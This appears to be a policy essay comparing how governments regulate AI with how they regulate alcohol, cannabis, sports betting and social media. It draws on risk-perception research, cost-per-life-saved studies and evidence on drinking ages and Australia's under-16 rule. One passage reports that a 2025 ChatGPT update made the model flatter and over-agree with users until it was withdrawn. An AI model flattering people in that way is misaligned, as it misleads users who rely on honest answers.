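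Six of the companies have also made promises by signing a plan built on independent audits and internal controls, Duball reported on September 30 in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They have until December 31 to hire the auditors, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Aircraft makers also do much of their own checking, but the law lets the regulator ground their planes.

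Congress has several proposals that would go further. In September, senators were negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three other proposals, none of which overrides stronger state laws:

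| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the company | Independent organizations |
| Approval before release | Required | Not required, but the government may block a release | Not required, but the government may block a model |
| Binding federal safety standards | Approval depends on the review | Yes | No |

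MONITOR comes closest to the FDA. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would let the government limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. These provisions bear directly on the self-improving systems that Tegmark wants to ban. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, although the government could order emergency halts almost immediately.

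Any such law also has to define which models it covers. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials can check this number, but it measures the size of the training run, not how dangerous the model is. A company that finds a more efficient training method could build a more capable model and stay below the threshold.

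## Telling bias from real differences

The test often finds a rule that applies to AI but not to the comparable risk, or the reverse, and neither the size of the harm nor the cost of preventing it explains the difference. Some people will blame irrational fear, and others will answer that AI is different. Researchers have argued over the same two explanations since the 1960s, mostly about nuclear power, chemicals and cars.

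### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society finds an acceptable balance between benefits and accidental deaths by trial and error. If so, past accident records show how much risk people will accept. Starr plotted the death rates of various activities against their benefits and concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also thought that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit. On his figures, a driverless car would have to be about 1,000 times safer for a pedestrian than for its passenger.

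Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit B to the power of 1.8, and for involuntary ones to about the sixth power. The ratio between the two risks is then proportional to

B^1.8 / B^6 = B^(−4.2),

so it shrinks about 18-fold whenever the benefit doubles, and no single figure such as 1,000 describes it. The involuntary curve also rested on only four points. One was natural hazards, which have no benefit, so Starr had placed it arbitrarily. Another was electricity, which he valued at about $1,000 per person a year, while a different and equally reasonable method gives $100.

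Otway and Cohen doubted Starr's number, but they did not doubt that people care about control and about being able to avoid a risk. Starr's method has another weakness for a consistency test. It treats as acceptable whatever society has tolerated, so it could never show that society tolerates too much drinking or too little nuclear power.

### Dread and familiarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 people, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. They also scored each one on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills many people at once. These scores tended to move together, and two underlying factors accounted for most of the pattern. One, dread, covers risks that feel frightening,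 catastrophic and likely to be fatal. The other, unknown risk, covers those that are new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood.

Slovic's 1987 review of this research, *Perception of Risk*, reported that people most want strict regulation of the hazards they dread. The League members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30, while a group of experts ranked it 20th. The experts' ratings mostly followed the number of deaths each hazard causes a year.

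Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans. People ranked the risks in nearly the same order in both studies, with a correlation of 0.83. But in 1978 half of all judgments were that an activity should be safer, compared with about a quarter in the new study. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns use scales from 1 to 7, where 1 means that people take the risk voluntarily or know it precisely.

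| | Perceived risk | How many times safer it should be | Involuntary | Unknown to those exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Alcohol | 39 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Skiing | 29 | 12.1 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Food coloring | 17 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

People thought alcohol more than twice as risky as food coloring, yet they accepted alcohol as it is and wanted food coloring to be three times safer. This looks like the double standard that critics of AI rules complain about, but the participants may have been applying one standard about consent to both, because they thought that drinkers choose and understand their risk while people who eat food coloring often do neither. Neither explanation fits skiing, which is as voluntary and familiar as drinking but which people wanted to be 12 times safer. The figures for how much safer people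 wanted each risk to be came from only 33 people, so a few extreme answers could have changed them a lot.

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, thinks researchers have made too much of dread and novelty. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), he points out that the early studies explained a group's average ratings, which hide disagreement between its members. Characteristics such as dread and novelty explain 60 percent or more of the variation in averages but only about 20 percent of the variation between individuals. Novelty had a weak influence, and dread may be a result of judging something dangerous rather than a cause of that judgment. He thinks a better predictor is whether people feel that a technology tampers with nature.

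Sjöberg's 1999 survey found that Swedes thought computers and the internet were much riskier for others than for themselves. Researchers had mostly seen this pattern with habits such as smoking and drinking, which people believe they can control. A poll that asks about the risks of AI without saying who faces them will probably get the higher rating that people give for others.

### What society pays to save a year of life

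Economists look for unequal treatment in what governments and companies spend. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States, from vaccinations to limits on asbestos.

| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
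| Controlling toxic substances | $2.8 million |
| All measures | $42,000 |

A year of life saved by controlling toxic substances cost about 150 times as much as one saved by medicine. In a follow-up study of 185 life-saving measures, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that spending the same money differently could save 60,200 more lives a year. Graham called this loss "statistical murder" and later ran the White House office that reviews regulations.

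Law professor Lisa Heinzerling reports in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002) that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental controls, and that the government had never put 79 of those into effect. Officials had rejected many of them because they cost too much. Rejecting a rule that would cost a billion dollars does not free a billion dollars to spend on ambulances. Tengs replied that the study had assumed zero spending on only 20 of the 185 measures, and that according to experts she had consulted, some companies took such steps without a rule. Heinzerling found it implausible that companies would volunteer to spend millions of dollars per life saved. In her *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response* (2002), she added that 81 of the 90 controls came from legal provisions that were already obsolete.

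So these studies are good evidence that some proposals cost far more per life saved than others, but much weaker evidence that governments treat similar risks inconsistently. The rejected rules even suggest consistency, since officials who turn down a very expensive rule are applying a limit. A comparison between alcohol and AI can go wrong in the same way. Legislators have proposed many AI rules and adopted few, so comparing the proposals with the alcohol laws now in force would make AI look more heavily regulated than it is.

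Heinzerling had criticized an earlier table on related grounds in 1998. In that table, by the White House economist John Morrall, the cost per life saved ran up to $72 billion. She showed that much of the spread in costs came from discounting, which counts a death prevented in the future as less than one prevented today. Cancer often takes decades to develop. At 10 percent a year, the rate the White House budget office then used, a death prevented 30 years from now counts as 1/1.1³⁰, or about a seventeenth of a death. Discounting alone therefore makes a rule against a carcinogen with that delay look about 17 times as expensive per life saved.

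The law professor John Donohue defended discounting future lives in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*. One argument for it, which Tengs also used, is that invested money grows. If a million dollars can save one life today and earns 5 percent a year, waiting a year would save 1.05 lives. Someone who values all lives equally whenever they are saved would therefore wait forever. Heinzerling calls this fantastical, since nobody behaves this way. Both sides can agree that AI and the risk it is compared with need the same discount rate. Otherwise slow harms, such as the long-term effects of relying on a chatbot, will look smaller or larger for no good reason.

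Published figures also need checking. In a popular account for NCPA, a Texas think tank, Tengs wrote that putting seat belts on 3 percent of school buses costs $1.6 million and saves one child's life a year, at $2.8 million per year of life. Those numbers can't all be right, because saving a child with 60 years to live for $1.6 million costs about $27,000 per year of life. Tables like these also don't always favor less regulation. In *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics*, Graham says that cost-benefit analysis also helped him defend and advance life-saving rules while he was in the White House.

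### When people see both cases at once

People who judge two cases separately may reject their own judgments when they see the cases together. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, attribute this to category-bound thinking, in which people compare a case mainly with others of the same kind. In one experiment, people acting as jurors decided how much to punish a company. In one case, a child was burned because a firm's pajamas weren't fire-resistant enough. In another, a bank's dishonest dealings cost a second bank $10 million. People who saw one case at a time punished the dishonest bank more. When people saw both, they raised the award in the child's case above the award against the bank. Across several such pairs, awards for injuries more than doubled when people could compare them with financial losses.

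The paper reports a similar pattern in government penalties. At the time, American law capped the fine for a serious violation of workplace safety rules at $7,000, while violating a law protecting wild birds could cost $25,000. Each cap may look reasonable next to other fines from the same agency, and hardly anybody compares fines across agencies.

They also describe punishments with a formula:

punishment in dollars = outrageousness of the behavior × severity of the harm × translation factor.

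People from very different backgrounds largely agreed on how outrageous a company's behavior was, at least when the harms were of one type, but they didn't agree on how many dollars a given degree of outrage should translate to. So if one committee set penalties for AI companies and another set them for brewers, their fines could differ by a factor of 10 even if both were equally angry. That gap would come from the committees' different dollar scales, not from a real difference between AI and beer or a bias against either.

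The experiment supports comparing AI with several hazards side by side, but such comparisons can also mislead. People who see two cases together tend to focus on what the cases share, such as injuries, and may neglect a feature that only one has. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge in *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* that the law professor Mark Kelman has questioned how much coherence matters. People also agree less about how to rank harms of different kinds than harms of the same kind, so some disagreement will remain after any comparison.

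### Two readings of the same evidence

On one reading, most unequal treatment of risks comes from predictable mistakes. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) asked people how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated vivid causes, such as homicide and tornadoes, and underestimated less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. This effect of vivid examples, called availability, is part of Sunstein's explanation for the appeal of the strong precautionary principle. The economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi add in *Risk within Reason* that people have great trouble telling a risk of one in 10 million from one in 100,000, although the second is 100 times as large. Status quo bias, a preference for things because they are already in place, would explain why people accept the risks of alcohol but reject much smaller new ones.

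Industries also shape the rules. In November 2025, trade groups for brewers, distillers and winemakers urged senators to keep the ban on intoxicating hemp products, which compete with theirs. The AI industry spends money on both sides of the debate over its regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to back candidates who favor light regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants stronger safeguards. A gap in how two risks are treated deserves more suspicion when it matches the interests of a well-organized industry, though lobbying doesn't show that a rule is wrong.

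On the other reading, the public notices things that death counts leave out. Slovic came to see much of what he had measured as legitimate concern about who controls a risk and who benefits from it. Hansson similarly distinguishes risk as a noun from risk as a verb. Experts measure the size of *a risk*, while many other people object to the act of *risking* somebody, which raises questions about intention, consent and fairness.

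Hansson also thinks it can be rational to distrust experts, because they have been wrong before. Suppose experts put the chance of a fatal accident at one in a million, and there is a 1 percent chance that their analysis is badly mistaken and the true figure is one in 1,000. Then the overall chance is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 times the official estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Trust in authorities explains less than many researchers assumed. Sjöberg puts it at about 10 percent of the variation in how people perceive risks. He found that a belief that science doesn't have all the answers matters more than distrust of particular experts. With AI this belief is hard to dismiss, since developers themselves can't fully explain how their models work.

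Even a strong reaction to a single accident can be reasonable. Slovic observed that an accident in a familiar system, such as a train wreck, teaches people little, while a small one in an unfamiliar system may be a warning. Suppose an old product has killed 1,000 people in 10 billion hours of use, and a new one has killed one person in 10 million hours. The rates are the same, but one more death raises the estimate for the old product by 0.1 percent and doubles the estimate for the new one. By the same reasoning, people should become less worried when nothing happens, since another 10 million hours without a death should halve the estimate for the new product.

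Dan Kahan, a law professor who worked with Slovic, argued that people's values determine which risks they notice. In a 2009 experiment on nanotechnology, which few Americans knew much about, he and his colleagues found that balanced information pushed people further apart, with those who value free enterprise seeing more benefits and those who value equality seeing more dangers. Sjöberg says an older theory of this kind has had little empirical success. If Kahan is right, better information won't settle every disagreement about AI, and some of what looks like bias is an unstated dispute over values.

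### How people judge AI

The results of surveys that compare AI with other hazards depend on the question. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,000 specialists to rate the severity of various risks. Harmful effects of AI ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next 10, compared with 31st and sixth in the 2025 report. Respondents ranked misinformation, which AI makes easier, separately and much higher. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 46 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 66 percent for nuclear weapons, 53 percent for pandemics and 52 percent for climate change. These surveys don't show unusual panic about AI, at least compared with other catastrophes.

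AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public. In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in April 2025, 56 percent of American AI experts and 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The experts know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it. Majorities of both groups had little confidence that companies would develop it responsibly.

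Experiments on mistakes show more directly whether people hold machines to a different standard. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) had participants bet on forecasts made by either a person or a statistical model. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it, even though it forecast better than people did. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, described crashes in which a driverless car was not at fault. Participants still judged its maker more liable than a human driver or an ordinary carmaker in the same position, apparently because knowing the car was driverless led them to imagine how it could have avoided the crash. The car's behavior was the same in each case, so this is fairly good evidence of bias.

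In other experiments, people judge machines less harshly than humans. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues (2023) found that people felt less outrage when an algorithm discriminated in hiring than when a person did, because they didn't see the algorithm as prejudiced. Xin Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 163 studies of whether people prefer AI or human decisions. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and the task didn't call for personal attention. Otherwise they tended to prefer a human. So there is no general prejudice against machines to correct for in every case.

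A real difference may justify part of the demand that driverless cars be safer than human drivers. In a survey of 499 people in China, Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) estimated that driverless cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers before people would tolerate them. Suppose the worst fifth of drivers cause half of all deaths. The other four-fifths then have an average death rate of 0.5/0.8, or 63 percent of the overall rate. A car only 10 percent safer than the average driver would make most of them less safe, so they should want one at least 1.6 times as safe as average. That leaves a factor of about 2.5 to 3 unexplained. Azim Shariff and colleagues (2021) found that people demand very safe cars partly because they overrate their own driving, which would account for some of the rest. Giving up control doesn't seem to justify the remainder, because passengers also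 give it up in taxis and buses, and hardly anyone refuses a taxi because its driver is merely average.

### Four questions for any claimed difference

When someone names a feature that is supposed to justify a gap, it has to survive four questions.

1. Is the feature present in the kind of AI under discussion, and more so than in the comparator?
2. Does it change how people treat other hazards that have it?
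3. Is it large enough to explain the gap?
4. Would the speaker still cite it if it pointed the other way?

In Tengs's study, the median cost per year of life saved is about 58 times higher for controlling toxic substances than for preventing injuries. One defense of this gap is that toxic substances often cause cancer, and people fear a slow death from cancer more than a sudden one. Toxic substances do often cause cancer, and British safety regulators have valued preventing a cancer death at twice the usual figure. But a factor of two still leaves a 29-fold gap. Some of that exists because the study included rules that never took effect, and uncertainty about the science might explain more, but any gap that remains has no justification yet.

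The last question identifies reasons that people use only when convenient. Suppose a company says that regulators should leave its chatbot alone because adults can decide for themselves. If it also sells software that screens job applicants, the same reason supports stricter rules for that product, because applicants can't decline to be screened. If the company then drops the reason, it probably had a different one for opposing rules on its chatbot.

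The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) designed the reversal test to detect status quo bias. When someone thinks that moving a quantity in one direction would be bad, one asks whether moving it in the other direction would also be bad. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level happens to be about the best one. For example, someone who opposes any new duty on chatbot companies can be asked whether to repeal existing ones. A person who rejects both changes may have a good answer, such as the cost of changing rules people rely on. But Starr's defense of the status quo is especially weak for AI, because society has had little time to find the right level by trial and error.

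Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal, which supposes that outside events are about to change the quantity and asks whether one would act to keep it where it is. The American beer tax is a real example. The main federal rate has been $18 a barrel since 1991, and inflation has since cut its value by more than half. Someone who thinks the tax is about right today should want Congress to raise it every year to match inflation. People who oppose any increase are accepting a steady cut, which they might find harder to defend if Congress had to vote for it.

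### The usual candidates

| Feature | Does AI have it? | Does it count for other hazards? | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Chatbot users choose; people whom AI screens or films don't | Yes, as with medical treatment | Stricter rules for AI that people can't avoid |
| Age | Many users are minors | Yes, for all four comparators | Special rules for minors |
| Harm to others | Fraud, fake images and crashes | Yes, as with drunk driving | Stricter rules for those uses |
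| Novelty | Yes, but less each year | Yes, as with new medicines | Extra monitoring for a time |
| Speed of change | Yes | Yes, when a maker changes a medicine | Repeated tests |
| One fault reaching millions | Yes, for popular systems | Yes, as with aircraft and food | Gradual release, quick withdrawal |
| Personal adaptation | Increasingly | Sometimes | Limits on particular features |
| Repair by update | Only if the company controls the system | Yes, as with car recalls | Looser checks for faults that do little harm before repair |
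| Breadth of benefits | Yes, for general systems | Yes, as with electricity | Narrow rules instead of bans |

Consent differs more between uses of AI than between AI and alcohol, and it is a matter of degree. Participants in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study rated smoking as one of the most voluntary risks on the list, although most smokers started young and many can't stop. Dependence on a chatbot weakens consent in the same way. Ignorance weakens it too, and the long-term effects of companion chatbots are still unknown, whereas drinkers have centuries of experience to draw on. This supports telling users what is known, and perhaps tighter rules for features that create dependence, but it can't support tighter rules for chatbots than for slot machines, which can also create dependence.

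Age passes the first two questions easily, but it can explain only a gap in rules for young people. It doesn't justify requiring approval for a product that adults use, or explain why Americans can open most social media accounts at 13 but can't buy beer until 21.

Harm to others is a real difference between risks, but it often supports a conclusion people don't expect. It strongly supports rules against AI fraud. But it weakens the case for treating companion chatbots more strictly than beer, because alcohol tops the British drug ranking due to the harm it does to people other than the drinker.

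Novelty justifies caution while evidence is scarce, and the caution should ease as evidence accumulates. European regulators mark new medicines for additional monitoring, usually for five years. ChatGPT is now four years old, so a rule that rests on novelty alone should have a review date. The risk of irreversible harm is a separate reason for caution that doesn't weaken with time.

Companies can update AI systems quickly. Supporters of strict rules often argue that this makes old safety evidence unreliable, while opponents argue that it lets companies fix faults overnight. A fair argument has to count both effects. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The update made the product worse for hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but OpenAI withdrew it within days. By contrast, carmakers began recalling Takata's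 exploding airbags in 2008, and years later millions of cars still had them. The ability to update is a good reason not to demand long trials for faults that people notice quickly, but it offers little protection against harms that build up over years, and none for models that people have already downloaded.

When one fault can reach millions of people, the pattern of harm changes more than its average size, much as a rare disaster can have the same expected toll as a steady 10 deaths a year. Someone who cares only about averages should treat the two patterns alike, but hospitals can't, and there are inexpensive precautions against a shared fault. If a product has a million users, the company can give each update to 1 percent of them first, so that a fault that shows up within a few days injures at most 10,000 people instead of up to a million. Aviation regulators also guard against shared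 faults when they ground every aircraft of a type after one or two crashes.

Personal adaptation is the difference people most often take for granted. In an experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), 900 people debated either a person or GPT-4 online. GPT-4 was more persuasive than people when it knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, and about as persuasive without them. But in experiments on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring messages to the individual made little difference compared with how developers had trained the model. So AI can adapt to individuals, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and an uncertain effect can't explain a large gap between how AI and other risks are treated. Both studies covered only short conversations. A chatbot that learns about one person over months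 might have a larger effect, but a social media feed that adapts to each user raises the same worry.

Opponents of regulation cite the breadth of AI's benefits more than any other feature. Electric power ranked as the most beneficial of the 30 technologies in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study, yet governments still license power companies and inspect wiring. Broad benefits are a much stronger argument against a ban, which removes all of them, than against a rule that affects one use. A duty to report break-ins by AI agents, for example, would barely reduce the help AI gives students or doctors. People who cite broad benefits should also accept that a lack of them counts against narrow products, such as a chatbot that only provides companionship.

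Several of these features overlap, so the same reason can be counted more than once. Novelty, speed of change and personal adaptation all worry people partly because they leave regulators with poor evidence. Someone who gives them as three reasons for requiring approval, then adds scientific uncertainty as a fourth, may have only one reason. To check, they can imagine that a regulator had ten years of good data on the current version of a chatbot and on how it treats each kind of user. If a feature would no longer worry them, their concern about it was the missing evidence.

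## Choosing which treatment to change

When no real difference explains a gap between the rules for AI and the rules for another risk, at least one of the two treatments is wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. A government can tighten the laxer treatment, loosen the stricter one, or copy only one tool that works.

Suppose two products each kill 100 people a year when nobody regulates them. Only one needs a licence, and licensing prevents 60 of its 100 deaths. If licensing costs $60 million a year, or $1 million per death prevented, the government should probably extend it to the other product. If it costs $3 billion, or $50 million per death, the government should probably abolish it. But if a yearly inspection accounts for only $30 million of the $3 billion and prevents 50 of the 60 deaths, the government should inspect both products and drop the other licensing requirements, which cost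 nearly $300 million for each additional death they prevent. The two products are treated inconsistently in all three cases, so the choice of which treatment to change has to depend on what the rules achieve and how much they cost.

### The drinking age

Americans just under 21 can't legally buy alcohol and those just over 21 can, though the two groups hardly differ otherwise. *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2009) used a method called regression discontinuity to measure the effect of legal access to alcohol at this cutoff. At 21, the number of days on which people drank jumped by 21 percent and their death rate by 9 percent. An earlier version of the paper gave increases of 14 percent for deaths in motor vehicle accidents, 15 percent for suicides, and 30 percent for alcohol overdoses and other alcohol-related deaths.

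About 90 in 100,000 Americans around the age of 21 die each year, so a 9 percent increase is about eight more deaths per 100,000, or 320 among the roughly four million people who are 21. If 18- to 20-year-olds responded in the same way, a drinking age of 18 would cause something like 1,000 more deaths a year.

The method fails if something else changes suddenly at 21. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use*, a study of drivers killed in crashes, finds it unlikely that leaving education or starting full-time work explains the jump, because the change at 21 is so sharp. Other data are mostly consistent with this. Carpenter and Dobkin (2017), in *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Morbidity in the United States*, found that hospital admissions and emergency visits also rise at 21. DeSimone, using deaths from 2007 to 2015, concluded that a lower drinking age would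 substantially raise deaths from alcohol, though the effect on suicide has shrunk since the financial crisis.

A jump in deaths at age 21 shows that legal access to alcohol kills some people, but imposing an age limit may not prevent all of those deaths. Jeffrey Miron and Elina Tetelbaum (2009) compared states over time and found that higher drinking ages reduced road deaths mainly in states that had raised them before Congress applied pressure. Perhaps the states that acted under pressure were also reluctant to enforce the law.

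### Minimum prices, legal cannabis and sports betting

In May 2018, Scotland set a minimum price of 50 pence per unit of alcohol (10 milliliters of pure alcohol), so a 700-milliliter bottle of vodka had to cost at least £14. This mostly affected cheap, strong drinks, which heavy drinkers buy most. Grant Wyper and colleagues (2023) compared Scotland with England, which had no such rule, over the next 32 months. They estimated that the minimum price reduced deaths caused entirely by alcohol by 13.4 percent, or 156 a year. Hospital admissions also seemed to fall, but chance could explain that.

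Scotland's alcohol deaths rose during the pandemic despite the minimum price, so the estimate depends on England being a good guide to what would have happened without it. The policy also left the extra money with shops, where a tax would have given it to the government, and some poor, dependent drinkers cut back on food or heating instead of alcohol. Even so, this is good evidence that a modest rule can reduce deaths from a very old product.

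Cannabis legalization provides evidence about the effects of loosening restrictions. Stephanie Zellers and colleagues compared identical twins living in different American states, which removes most differences in genes and upbringing. The twin in a state with legal recreational cannabis used it about 20 percent more often. Legalization also spared many people a criminal record. American police made more than 800,000 marijuana arrests in 2007 and about 200,000 in 2024, although arrests for other crimes fell too.

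The harm from more frequent use is harder to measure. Daniel Myran and colleagues (2025) report that the share of new schizophrenia cases in Ontario linked to cannabis use disorder rose from 3.7 percent to 10.3 percent, but the overall rate of schizophrenia stayed about the same. Cannabis may have caused more cases while other causes declined, or doctors may have diagnosed more cannabis problems in people who would have become ill anyway.

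The details of the rules made a clearer difference. After legalization, Canadian hospitals admitted more small children who had accidentally eaten cannabis, and the increase was larger in provinces that allowed cannabis sweets than in Quebec, which didn't. A government could therefore loosen a ban on cannabis and still ban the sale of cannabis sweets.

Legal sports betting has turned out worse for some households than its low average losses suggest. Scott Baker and colleagues (2024) compared American households before and after their states legalized it. People mostly paid for their bets by investing less, not by cutting back on other gambling, and households that were already short of money ran up more credit card debt and overdrafts. Brett Hollenbeck and colleagues (2024) found that average credit scores fell by only about 0.3 percent, but bankruptcies rose by roughly a quarter. About 1,700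 in every million American adults file for bankruptcy in a typical year, so that increase would be around 430 more per million. The damage was greater in states that allowed online betting than in states that allowed only in-person betting. Governments therefore have a reason to reconsider the rules for betting on phones, whatever they decide about AI.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Australia's rule is the closest of these to an age limit on chatbots, because it applies to an online product and leaves age checks to companies. Its first results are weak. The table compares the weeks around its start in December 2025 with the months after.

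| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10–15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Under-16s with an account, in figures the regulator released earlier | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Daily social media use, ages 12–13 | 51% | 49% |
| Daily social media use, ages 14–15 | 78% | 69% |
| Daily social media use, ages 16 and over | 80% | 89% |
| Parents unaware that their child had used social media in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

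The first and last rows come from *Early days, early insights* (2026) by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The second row comes from The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026). That figure appears to rest on parents' reports, which would probably exaggerate the drop because parents had become less aware of what their children were doing. People without an account can also still use a platform by watching some videos without logging in or borrowing someone else's account. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that 81.5 percent of the children had still used a restricted platform in the past four weeks.

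The daily-use figures come from *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 436 adolescents just before the rule began and 408 of them again three months later. Like Carpenter and Dobkin, the researchers looked for a jump at the legal age, here 16, but found no clear one. They estimated that the rule reduced the share of daily users by 5 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from 92 points fewer to 83 points more, which rules out almost nothing. Only 87 adolescents were close enough to 16 to be included in the estimate, and the researchers had planned the study to detect a difference of 45 points. Daily use fell by 9 points at ages 14 and 15 and rose by 9 points among the older group, which might be an effect of the rule or chance in a small sample.

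The Australian government defended its social media ban by likening it to minimum drinking ages, according to *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026). But a bar that serves a 15-year-old can lose its licence, and its staff can ask for ID. Half of the Australian children who still had accounts told eSafety that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1 percent had listed their age as 16 or over. In Britain, visits to pornography websites fell by 30 to 50 percent after those sites had to check ages, according to Barnes and colleagues. The real drop was probably smaller, because subscriptions to VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, also surged.

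Amrit Kaur Purba's editorial accompanying the Australian study warned against confusing a policy that doesn't work with one that nobody has properly carried out, BMJ Group reports. Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia’s Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* (2026) quotes her as writing that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one". In June, Australia said it would double the maximum penalty for companies that fail to uphold the rule, according to The Straits Times' *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms* (2026). If companies then check ages properly and young people's social media use still doesn't fall, the idea of a ban will look much weaker.

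The rule may also have moved some activity elsewhere. Children reported using messaging apps and online games more often, and the share using Pinterest rose from 16.6 to 21.8 percent. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots.

### What these results imply for AI

People who say that AI should be left alone because alcohol is legal assume that lawmakers treat alcohol correctly. The evidence suggests that many lawmakers are too lenient. The review *Area-Level Social Determinants of Alcohol-Related Mortality* found 32 studies of alcohol and drug policies, many of which link measures such as higher beer taxes and stricter drink-driving laws to fewer road deaths. Lithuania tightened its alcohol controls in 2009 and 2017, and *Alcohol control policies add to secular trends in all-cause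 mortality rates* found that death rates among young adults fell more in the following year than existing trends would predict.

American alcohol taxes are also low compared with the costs of drinking. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that excessive drinking cost the United States $249 billion in 2010, or about $2.05 per drink, of which governments paid about 80 cents. The federal tax on a can of beer is about five cents, and state taxes fall far short of making up the difference. Some of the $2.05 is earnings that heavy drinkers lose, and a higher tax would also take money from moderate drinkers who harm nobody, so the right tax may be well below $2.05, but it is probably higher than the present one.

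If alcohol is regulated too lightly, comparing it with AI supports stricter alcohol rules at least as well as it supports looser AI rules. Even if alcohol policy is about right, adults may buy alcohol only subject to taxes, licences and an age limit. Its legality is therefore an argument against banning AI, but gives no reason to reject milder rules.

The same reasoning applies to people who want to restrict chatbots because governments already restrict social media. If a rule fails, its existence is a poor reason to copy it. The many countries copying Australia don't strengthen the case, because they are following one experiment and have not each found that the rule works. Britain announced its own age limit of 16 in June 2026. The UK government noted that nine in ten parents backed a ban, but the policy's popularity doesn't show that it works.

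A rule that works for another risk won't necessarily work for AI. The drinking age is enforced through shops and bars, and the harm it prevents is mostly sudden. Someone who wants a similar age limit for AI has to explain who would check ages, what children would do instead of using AI, and why the limit would reduce harm.

### Acting early or late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to control a new technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

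Suppose a company could remove a risky feature for $1 billion today or for $4 billion in five years, once users rely on it. If the feature is harmful, it does $500 million of damage a year. After five years, everyone will know whether it is harmful. Acting now costs $1 billion either way. Waiting costs nothing if the feature is harmless, but $6.5 billion if it is harmful ($2.5 billion in damage plus $4 billion for removal). Acting now is therefore cheaper on average if the probability of harm is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. If removal would still cost $1 billion in five years, the break-even probability would be 1/3.5, or about 29 percent. When a change gets more expensive over time, less evidence is needed to justify making it early, but some evidence is still needed.

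Habit can make a restriction on social media less effective. Barnes and colleagues suggest that teenagers may have kept using social media partly because it is habitual and central to their friendships. Younger children may be easier to reach. eSafety found that parents of children aged 10 to 12 had come to feel less pressure to conform to what other parents allowed, a change that was less clear among parents of older children. Gilbert (2026), in *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, reports research suggesting that the age of first use may matter as much as restrictions on access. An age limit might then do more for children who haven't started than for those who have, and its effect might take years to appear.

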